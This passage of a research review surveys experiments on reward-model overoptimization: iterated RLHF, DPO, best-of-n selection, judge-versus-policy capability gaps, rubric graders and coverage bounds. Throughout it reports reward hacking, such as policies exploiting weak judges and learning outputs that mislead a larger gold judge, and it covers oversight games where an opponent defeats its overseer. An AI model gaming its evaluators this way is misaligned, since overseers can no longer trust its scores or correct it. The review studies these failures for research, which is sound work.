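With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.36 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. Four rounds that together cover the same distance gain 1.28 each, or 5.1 in total. The improvement from using k rounds, b·d·log k, comes entirely from the term that Gao and colleagues associate with extremal error. A new reward model doesn't reduce the shortfall in a, because it is as noisy as the old one.

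The calculation assumes that every new reward model has the same constants and that distances add up across rounds. It also implies that the gain grows without limit as rounds become more frequent, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge cannot be true.

Later experiments support a more modest benefit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization tended to decrease with each round, but so did the gains. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable but limited how far optimization could go. Policies that started from a later point often failed to recover from early overoptimization, and the formula does not account for this lasting damage. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates made a simple scoring model agree with the expert reward again, but the policy overoptimized the updated model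 within 200 training steps in every round. New data can correct the errors a policy has already found without making the next reward model harder to exploit.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on human comparisons without a reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the starting policy. The lack of a separate proxy to exploit gives some reason to hope that overoptimization would disappear.

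In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) report that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train no separate reward model. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons and seven strengths of KL penalty. They tested DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 then judged how often a model's summary beat a human-written one. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model increased. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

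Gao's reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but are not enough to determine the formula.

The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest overoptimized much less. In direct alignment, the policy serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. The result therefore agrees with Gao's finding that larger proxies are harder to overoptimize, despite seeming to conflict with Gao's result on policy size.

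Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons that don't determine a unique policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which start out equally likely. The data contain two comparisons, one favoring A over B and the other favoring B over A. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability then fully satisfies DPO's training objective. The policy could give them a half each, or it could give them one in a million each and put almost all the probability on C, which nobody has rated. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

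This is one concrete way extremal failure can happen, but we can't tell from the toy problem how much of the decline in the summaries it explains. The experiment does count against the simple causal explanation that length alone caused the decline, since a correction that discouraged length for its own sake changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

The proxy can also be a written rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics reached its highest gold score, 31.2% on a different medical test, near step 240. Its gold score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

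### When the curve has to turn

Not every imperfect proxy makes true quality rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that overstates every score by the same amount. This proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting harder for a high score never does systematic harm.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the general case for methods that only select among a policy's outputs. They rank all possible outputs by proxy score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and write r(u) for the true reward at rank u. The rank of the output that best-of-n selects has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so a larger n shifts weight towards the top of the ranking. They distinguish four cases as n grows, in which the true reward rises throughout, falls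 throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

In their example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which rises until the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. On a scale where the best output has a value of 1, a single draw averages 0.19, best-of-12 averages 0.68, best-of-156 averages 0.19 again, and best-of-1,000 averages only 0.03. The proxy ranks outputs correctly up to the 92nd percentile, but a long search almost always selects an output above it.

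Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the curve of expected true reward changes direction at most once as the number of draws, n, grows, but this is too strong. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its reward model score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. If we keep the highest-scoring draw, the expected true reward is 0.40 for one draw, 0.61 for three, 0.05 for 45 and 0.63 for 1,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The proof goes wrong by applying a theorem about sign changes to a function that itself varies with n.

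A weaker statement does hold for best-of-n, where the curve changes direction at most as often as r(u) does. If the true reward rises and then falls along the ranking, the curve has at most one peak. With enough draws, only outputs from the very top of the ranking get selected, so the eventual result depends on their true reward. To predict whether a much longer search will help, a developer therefore needs true judgements of the highest-scoring outputs, since the reward model's accuracy on ordinary ones is a poor guide.

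Khalaf and colleagues tested this with small proxy models of 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model. They had 12,600 answers to select from for each of 800 prompts. Some proxies produced the hump. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to optimize at all.

The HedgeTune remedy calculates the best n for best-of-n sampling from a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. Another remedy, soft best-of-n, picks among the n candidates at random but favours high scores. An artificial test reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of 60,000 summaries. In that test, well-tuned soft selection beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached about 50. Both remedies need access to the true reward at least once, for calibration.

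### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found that the constants in their laws varied less regularly with the amount of preference data than with proxy size. Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for this in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The K part is the ceiling of σ√(2K), which holds for any proxy. The log M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons include on average at most 2pM relevant answers. When true rewards are normally distributed, the best of 2pM answers exceeds the average by no more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

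Aouad and colleagues also study a design that compares every pair among about √(2M) answers. They prove that, for large budgets, its gain is within a factor of √2 of this upper bound, even if annotators make random errors.

The practical advice is to set K near log(pM). A smaller K wastes data, while optimizing further exceeds what the data can support. Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, so the number of draws a dataset supports is proportional to the number of comparisons. The actual number is harder to determine because p is unknown for real datasets. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if every answer is relevant to every prompt, but only 5.7 nats, or about 800 draws, if one in a thousand is.

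Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

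However, plain log M explained 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy its fit is statistically indistinguishable from that of √log M. The square root fits the larger proxies better when the labels have no errors. When a third of the labels have random errors, the fits drop to about 95% or 96%, and log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy. The evidence is therefore strong that returns to preference data diminish very quickly, but weaker for the exact formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%.

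The experiment measured only the height of the peak, so the rule for choosing K still rests on the theory. The theory also doesn't explain why the gold score falls. It uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected reward given the comparisons, and with such a proxy, too much optimization doesn't help but does no harm. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must give high scores to answers that don't deserve them, as trained reward models evidently do. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers rather than training policies, so the law remains untested where training leads to answers that the starting policy would almost never give.

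### A gold model as a stand-in for people

Experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The imitation is imperfect because the gold model is also a neural network, often of a similar kind, and Gao and colleagues mention that reward models' scores are substantially correlated with each other. If the proxy and gold models share a weakness, the policy can exploit it while the gold score keeps rising, so the experiment understates the damage.

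Scores for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", taken from the paper's data, show how fallible a gold model can be. With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Averages over many prompts are much smoother, but they are still built from judgements like these.

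*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that one policy's rating by its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper describes this as a divergence between the proxy and a reference. It doesn't claim to identify a mechanism or to show that people would judge the policy's outputs to be worse.

There is good evidence that the hump is not an artefact of gold models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found it with human labellers two years before Gao's experiment. Optimizing the reward model first improved the summaries and then made them worse, until its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. OpenAI reported in 2022 that in its early work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move about 10 nats before the true objective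 began to fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a rise and fall in best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers can be checked without a second model.

Experiments with gold models can't show how large the effect is for people. Human labellers in the summarization study agreed with one another only about 67% of the time, whereas the labels from Gao's gold model were always consistent. People also sometimes prefer an answer that merely looks right. Gao and colleagues describe this gap between the labels and what labellers actually want as a separate source of overoptimization, and their experiment leaves it out. They cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. A gold model trained to reproduce those people's choices would have rewarded this behavior, and its score would have kept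 rising.

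## Experiments that vary the policy and its evaluator: does the capability gap matter?

A designer can also apply more optimization power by giving the same proxy to a more capable policy. Gao and colleagues saw little difference between their two policy sizes, but in simulations with hand-written rewards, more capable agents have sometimes done much worse.

### Larger agents with hand-written rewards

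Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: traffic control, social distancing in an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a consideration badly or ignored it, and one monitored only part of a road network. The researchers then made the agents more capable by enlarging the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, training for longer, allowing finer control over actions, and supplying better observations.

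As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, some cars had to merge onto a highway, and the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the network kept its cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, but the average commute became much longer. An observer extrapolating from the smaller networks' results would have had no warning of this change.

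The other four proxies show that capability alone doesn't cause a reversal. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score, the true reward. Another Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Larger networks didn't lower the true reward there, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. Network size and training time are therefore not interchangeable measures of optimization power.

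The evidence on actions and observations is more limited, since Pan and colleagues tested each in a single environment. With finer control in the traffic simulation, the proxy stayed about the same while the true reward fell. More frequent testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect in the epidemic simulation. In both cases the true reward fell without a clear rise in the proxy, which doesn't fit the usual pattern of overoptimization.

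The reversals occurred even though proxy and true reward were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy, early in training and again at the highest proxy score. The correlation was usually lower at the second measurement, but still high. They also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far a policy's actions departed from those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where chance is 50%.

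### Two accounts of why judges fail

One explanation of Goodhart failures is that the proxy breaks down when the policy becomes more capable than its evaluator. This can happen with an AI judge but not with a hand-written formula, which has no skill for a policy to surpass. A judge that can't solve a problem has to rely on how convincing the solution looks, and a policy that is better at the task can make errors the judge can't spot. If developers use each generation of models to judge the next, the judge will usually be weaker than the policy.

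Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. During training, the reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the correct ones. The policy's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner.

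These results fit the gap account, but they would also follow if only the judge's accuracy mattered, because weakening a judge both lowers its accuracy and widens the gap. In another comparison, Kenton and colleagues kept the same two models but also trained the policy to criticize each solution before the judge ruled on it. The judge's verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy held near a peak of about 75%. The gap between the judge and the policy's underlying ability was the same as before, so the gap alone does not determine the outcome.

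Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the gap a mathematical form. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent that wants to defeat the oversight, and they gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning. The overseer succeeds with probability

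p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G is the overseer's rating at the task and E_H is the opponent's. Equal ratings give 50%, and an opponent rated 400 points higher reduces the overseer's chance to 9%.

The task ratings depend in turn on general capability, which Engels and colleagues measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They assume that a task rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to do the task at all. The rating then rises linearly with general capability and levels off when further capability no longer helps. The slope differs between tasks and between the two roles in the same task.

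The general gap determines the result only if the two slopes are equal. Suppose the overseer and its opponent start with equal task ratings, and both then gain 200 points of general capability. If each of those points adds 1 to both task ratings, the overseer still has an even chance of winning. If each adds 1 to the overseer's rating and 1.5 to the opponent's, the opponent moves 100 points ahead and the overseer's chance falls to 36%, although the general gap hasn't changed. If the opponent's slope is zero, only the overseer's capability matters.

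In the debate game and a simulated war game, the overseer's rating improved with general capability, while the opponent's stayed roughly constant. In a game about finding flaws hidden in computer code, the opponent's rating rose faster than the overseer's. For a gap of 400 points in general capability, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate but only 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in the other three games, even when weaker models can oversee stronger ones in several stages. They prompted existing models to play and trained none of them against an overseer, so their results are only indirect evidence about optimization.

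The rival account is that the evaluator's own accuracy determines how much a policy can exploit it. On this account, the fewer wrong answers a judge accepts, the less there is to exploit, even for a capable policy. Distinguishing the two accounts requires comparing pairings that have similar capability gaps but different judges, or the same judge but different policies.

### Twelve pairings on school mathematics

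Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied both the policy and the judge on GSM8K. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of the problems. Wang trained them by reinforcement learning against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings. Each judge was given the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's estimated probability that the final answer was right.

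Wang measured a judge's accuracy before training by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each judge's threshold for accepting an answer was set where 80% of correct answers passed. The depth of exploitation is

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that passed before training and F is the share that passed between steps 101 and 150. A judge that goes from accepting 27% of wrong answers to accepting 86% has a depth of about 0.81.

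Wang defines the "capability gap" as the judge's lead over the policy, the reverse of the usual direction. It is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's initial accuracy. If the gap account is right, a larger lead should mean later and shallower exploitation. Wang planned two comparisons to test this, and the table gives the results for their four pairings.

| Comparison | Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Judge's lead | AUC | Steps to a depth of 0.5 | Final depth | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
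|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| A | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
| B | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| B | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger capability lead over the policy was exploited sooner and more severely, which contradicts the capability-gap explanation. That judge also had the lower AUC.

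Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between depth and AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the judge's lead was −0.30 (interval −0.80 to 0.34). Within each of the three model families that supplied judges of several sizes, the larger judge was exploited less deeply.

Results from the four judges used with both policies also count against the gap account. Replacing the smaller policy with the larger one reduced each judge's lead by 1.3 to 1.5. The depth changed from 0.98 to 0.97 for one judge, and from 0.82 to 0.65, 0.37 to 0.41 and 0.83 to 0.80 for the others. With the smaller policy, replacing the 7B judge with the 3B judge reduced the lead by only 0.35 but more than doubled the depth.

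Still, Wang could not formally separate the two accounts. For a given policy, the lead is the log-odds of the AUC minus a constant, so both measures put the judges in the same order. The orderings can differ only in comparisons between the two policies. The two correlations with depth differ by −0.38, but the interval runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The evidence on speed is weaker, because the intervals for both correlations include zero.

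Against the 7B judge, the larger policy reached a depth of 0.5 after about 90 steps and the smaller one after about 192, but this is weak evidence for the gap account. Exploitation of this judge flattened out just below 0.5, so small fluctuations can greatly change when a policy reaches that depth. The two policies reached a depth of 0.3 at almost the same time, after about 45 and 49 steps.

AUC does not fully explain the differences in depth either. An 8B Llama judge and the 3B Qwen judge had almost identical AUCs on the smaller policy, 0.842 and 0.844, but depths of 0.67 and 0.82. Wang also ran a blind test on three judges not used in the earlier analysis, and AUC correctly predicted the order of their depths, which a random guess would do one time in six.

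Exploiting the weakest judges sharply reduced accuracy. Against a 1B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept nearly all of its answers. No pairing showed a clear initial gain in accuracy, so these curves lack the early rise that Gao and colleagues found. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so it failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The smaller policy did not detectably improve even with correct rewards.

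The experiment barely tests the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. In eleven of the twelve pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired a 0.6B judge with the 1.5B policy, but that judge came from a different model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). Its depth was 0.98, close to the 0.97 of a larger judge with a slightly lower AUC. Both depths are so near the maximum that an effect of the capability gap could barely have shown up.

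A judge's AUC also depends partly on the policy it evaluates. All four judges that evaluated both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. A more capable policy may make fewer obvious mistakes, which leaves the judge with harder cases. If so, a capability gap could cause harm by making the judge less accurate, and the accounts would differ only on whether the gap still matters when accuracy is held fixed.

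### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers a wider range of sizes, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. The judges were generative reward models, which are language models that compare two texts and write out which is better. Some reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. Each policy wrote pairs of stories, and training shifted it towards the ones its judge preferred. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit.

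With a 4B reasoning judge, larger policies reached their best gold rating earlier. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run, at around step 460, while the 4B policy peaked near step 320 and the 8B policy near step 130. This is some of the best evidence for the gap account, since only the policy changed. However, the 8B policy also had the highest peak, so greater capability brought better writing at first and an earlier decline.

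The pattern disappeared with a 4B judge that gave only verdicts. Larger policies earned higher gold ratings, and the 8B policy was still near its best at step 450. The size gap between policy and judge was the same as before, so the early peak must also have depended on how the judge worked or how the researchers trained it.

Larger judges also helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For the 4B policy, the 14B judge was the best of the verdict-only judges, but among reasoning judges the 8B did slightly better than the 14B. In a formula fitted to the 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type, each doubling of policy size adds 176 rating points under verdict-only judges, and each doubling of judge size adds 136. Under reasoning judges, the gains are 119 and 116. These figures describe the average of the five best ratings in each run, so they can't show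 how much worse a larger policy might become after its peak.

The experiment also counts against a simple version of the accuracy account. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test of checkpoints from one 4B reasoning judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Accuracy on existing stories therefore does not determine how a judge will perform on the stories a policy learns to write.

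Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite ranking of judge types. They trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions, with a 120B model as the gold judge. An 8B policy trained against a 14B judge without reasoning showed severe reward hacking. The same policy scored high with the gold judge when trained against a 4B reasoning judge, which was half the policy's size.

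The policy earned those high scores by learning to produce outputs that misled the gold judge. The same approach worked on a public writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A policy can therefore mislead an evaluator much larger than itself. An evaluator that is more capable than the policy may be harder to exploit, but the policy may still find ways to mislead it.

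The two studies may disagree about reasoning because their gold models differ. Liu and colleagues used a gold model that reasons and trained their reasoning judges to imitate its reasoning, a step the researchers found essential. The gold model in the creative-writing experiment gave only verdicts. In both studies, the judges that worked more like the gold model appeared to train better policies, possibly because those judges shared the gold model's errors. When the creative-writing researchers asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from verdict-only training in 42 pairs, which is inconclusive.

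*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a simpler comparison, in which one 7B policy was trained against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The larger reward models gave better results. Answers tended to get longer in training with the 7B reward model, while their length stayed much more stable with the 72B one. As in the experiment with a weakened Gemini judge, a better evaluator also meant a smaller capability gap, so the result supports both accounts equally.

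### Weak and strong rubric graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) varied the evaluator and the policy separately. They trained a 7B policy to answer medical and science questions, and a grader checked each answer against a rubric written for that question. GPT-4o-mini served as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each domain.

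Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain.

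Policy size made much less difference. The researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. For all three sizes, the share of new credit that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. If the capability gap determined the rate of exploitation, a policy more than four times as large should have raised that rate noticeably.

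The larger policies also scored higher with the panel. The panel's score was highest at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B policy and step 400, the end of the run, for the 32B policy. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern with the reasoning judges in creative writing, where the largest policy peaked first. The tasks and training methods differed, so it is hard to say which pattern is more typical. Each rubric run also used only one random seed, and the researchers compared policy sizes only under the weak grader.

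A strong grader did not remove the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. In the strong grader's medical run, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. This failure resembles the traffic simulation, where the proxy was calculated correctly but left out people stuck on the ramp. Neither the gap account nor the accuracy account explains it, unless "accuracy" means agreement with the goal rather than correct use of the rubric.

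### A design that could separate the accounts

Small policies and few policy-evaluator pairings limit what these experiments can show. Wang used only two policies, the larger of which had 1.5 billion parameters. An experiment with only two policies could easily miss a threshold like those Pan and colleagues found. The creative-writing experiment included judges several times smaller than the policy, but it mostly changed one model's size at a time from a baseline of about 4 billion parameters. Kenton and colleagues let a policy exceed its judge in capability, but they never changed the policy's size.

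A better experiment would cross several policies with several judges, including some judges far weaker than the policy. Let A be the log-odds of the judge's accuracy and S the log-odds of the policy's skill. A simple model of the depth of exploitation is then

depth = a + bA + cS,

where a, b and c are constants and b is negative because better judges are harder to exploit. If only the judge's accuracy matters, c is zero. If only the judge's lead matters, c equals −b, so an increase in the policy's skill does as much harm as an equal reduction in the judge's accuracy does. Values between these would mean that both matter. Estimating c reliably would take more than two policies, and the model would need an extra term for sudden thresholds.

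Capable judges are usually more accurate, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the capability gap from that of the judge's accuracy. Researchers could try to make a weak judge and a strong judge equally accurate on the same answers by giving the weak judge help, such as a critic's comments or worked solutions to some of the problems, and limiting how long the strong judge may reason. If a capable policy still exploited the weak judge sooner, the gap would matter apart from its effect on accuracy. Adding random errors to the strong judge's verdicts would be a poor substitute, since a policy can't learn to exploit errors that change unpredictably each time.

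Accuracy itself has to be measured with care. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks where an answer must meet two conditions, such as having the right format and the right result. Suppose a checker judges only the format, and does so perfectly. If q is the share of failed answers whose format is nevertheless correct, the checker's AUC for overall success is

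1 − q/2.

As a policy masters the format, q, the share of its failures that come from wrong results, approaches 1. In the GSM8K experiment, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, which would lower a perfect format checker's AUC from 0.92 to 0.52 without any change to the checker.

An experimenter who saw only that decline might wrongly conclude that the policy had become too capable for its evaluator. To avoid this, Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on the kind of failure it is meant to catch, and keeping examples of that failure in the data even after the policy stops producing them. Testing every judge on the same set of answers would also show whether a capable policy lowers a judge's accuracy by writing harder cases or by finding errors specific to that judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which of those errors a policy will find.

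The task should have answers that a program can check, so that the experiment doesn't rely on a gold model that might share the judges' weaknesses. Small experiments need little compute. All of Wang's work, including 46 reinforcement learning runs, took the equivalent of about 67 hours on a single A100 processor. Pairing five policies with five judges, with four seeds per pair, would require 100 runs. Testing much larger policies would take far more compute, and for tasks that people can't check reliably, researchers would again need a substitute for the true goal.

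## Experiments on where a proxy's errors lie: distance, reach and shape

Two proxies with the same average accuracy can give very different results when optimized, because a test set samples outputs evenly while an optimizer selects only a few. Suppose a reward model ranks all answers correctly except for one worthless answer in 1,000, which it ranks above everything else. It still ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-10 sampling returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% and best-of-1,000 about 63%. If the reward model instead ranks one excellent answer in 1,000 below everything else, its accuracy is about the same, but a long search loses almost nothing because it finds other excellent answers.

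### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, flipping a different fraction of the preference labels for each. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. They measured the share of the possible gold improvement that a policy achieved by optimizing the proxy. The proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

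These correlations are useful, but policies trained on similarly accurate reward models could still differ widely. The slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* suggest that non-regressional Goodhart effects may be responsible.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimized policies. By contrast, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between its benchmark scores and performance on other tasks after best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n only selects among the starting policy's own outputs, so a test on ordinary outputs should predict the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning, as it did for Wen and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal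 test loss hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data.

How well accuracy predicts results also depends on which answers the test set compares. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results best when the test set paired middling answers with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy further, pairing very good answers with middling ones worked better.

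Accuracy also ignores the size of score differences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two accuracy levels, the more accurate reward model can improve the policy far more slowly than the less accurate one, because it gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. Slow improvement is a different problem from a decline in performance on the true goal.

### Distance from the starting policy

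A proxy's small error on ordinary outputs does more harm as the policy moves further from them, so it matters how that distance is measured. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods because it grows differently in each. In best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n, while Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

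An alternative that gives more weight to rare outputs is the coverage coefficient,

C = E[ π(y) / π₀(y) ], averaged over outputs y that π produces.

C is 1 when the policy hasn't changed, and a large value means the starting policy covers the new policy's outputs poorly. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1, or half of that in some papers, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is log C.

For best-of-n, the coverage C is about n/2 if no output appears twice, so it is about 500 for best-of-1,000. The policy described earlier that exploits a heavy-tailed reward has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, 300 times less than best-of-1,000, but its C is about a million, which is 2,000 times more.

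Coverage limits how much a proxy's errors can matter. If the proxy's mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is ε², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that its average error on the new policy's outputs is at most √(C·ε²). With ε² = 0.001, this limit is 0.03 for an unchanged policy and 0.7 for best-of-1,000, on a scale where the best answer is worth 1.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this limit is close to the best any method can guarantee. For every method, there is some case with that level of error in which the method falls short of a policy with coverage C by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²). Their upper bound on the shortfall for best-of-n has two parts, which are C/n and √(n·ε²) if we ignore constants and logarithms. As n grows, the first part falls because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, while the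 second rises because they are also more likely to include answers that the proxy scores wrongly. The choice of n affects both parts, and no value achieves the best possible guarantee in every case.

They propose a method with a separate setting for caution. It follows the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. Like the best policy under a Rényi limit, this policy never selects answers scoring below a cutoff. For a fixed penalty, the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

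Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 answers per question and selected among them with each of four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, a small language model's best-of-8,192 answers on GSM8K were 5.6% less accurate than single draws, while the cautious method kept accuracy about level. With the other three, best-of-8,192 improved accuracy by 4% to 13%. The distance was the same with all four reward models, so distance alone did not determine whether selection reduced accuracy.

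Many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because every correct answer in these tasks is equally good, and theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case.

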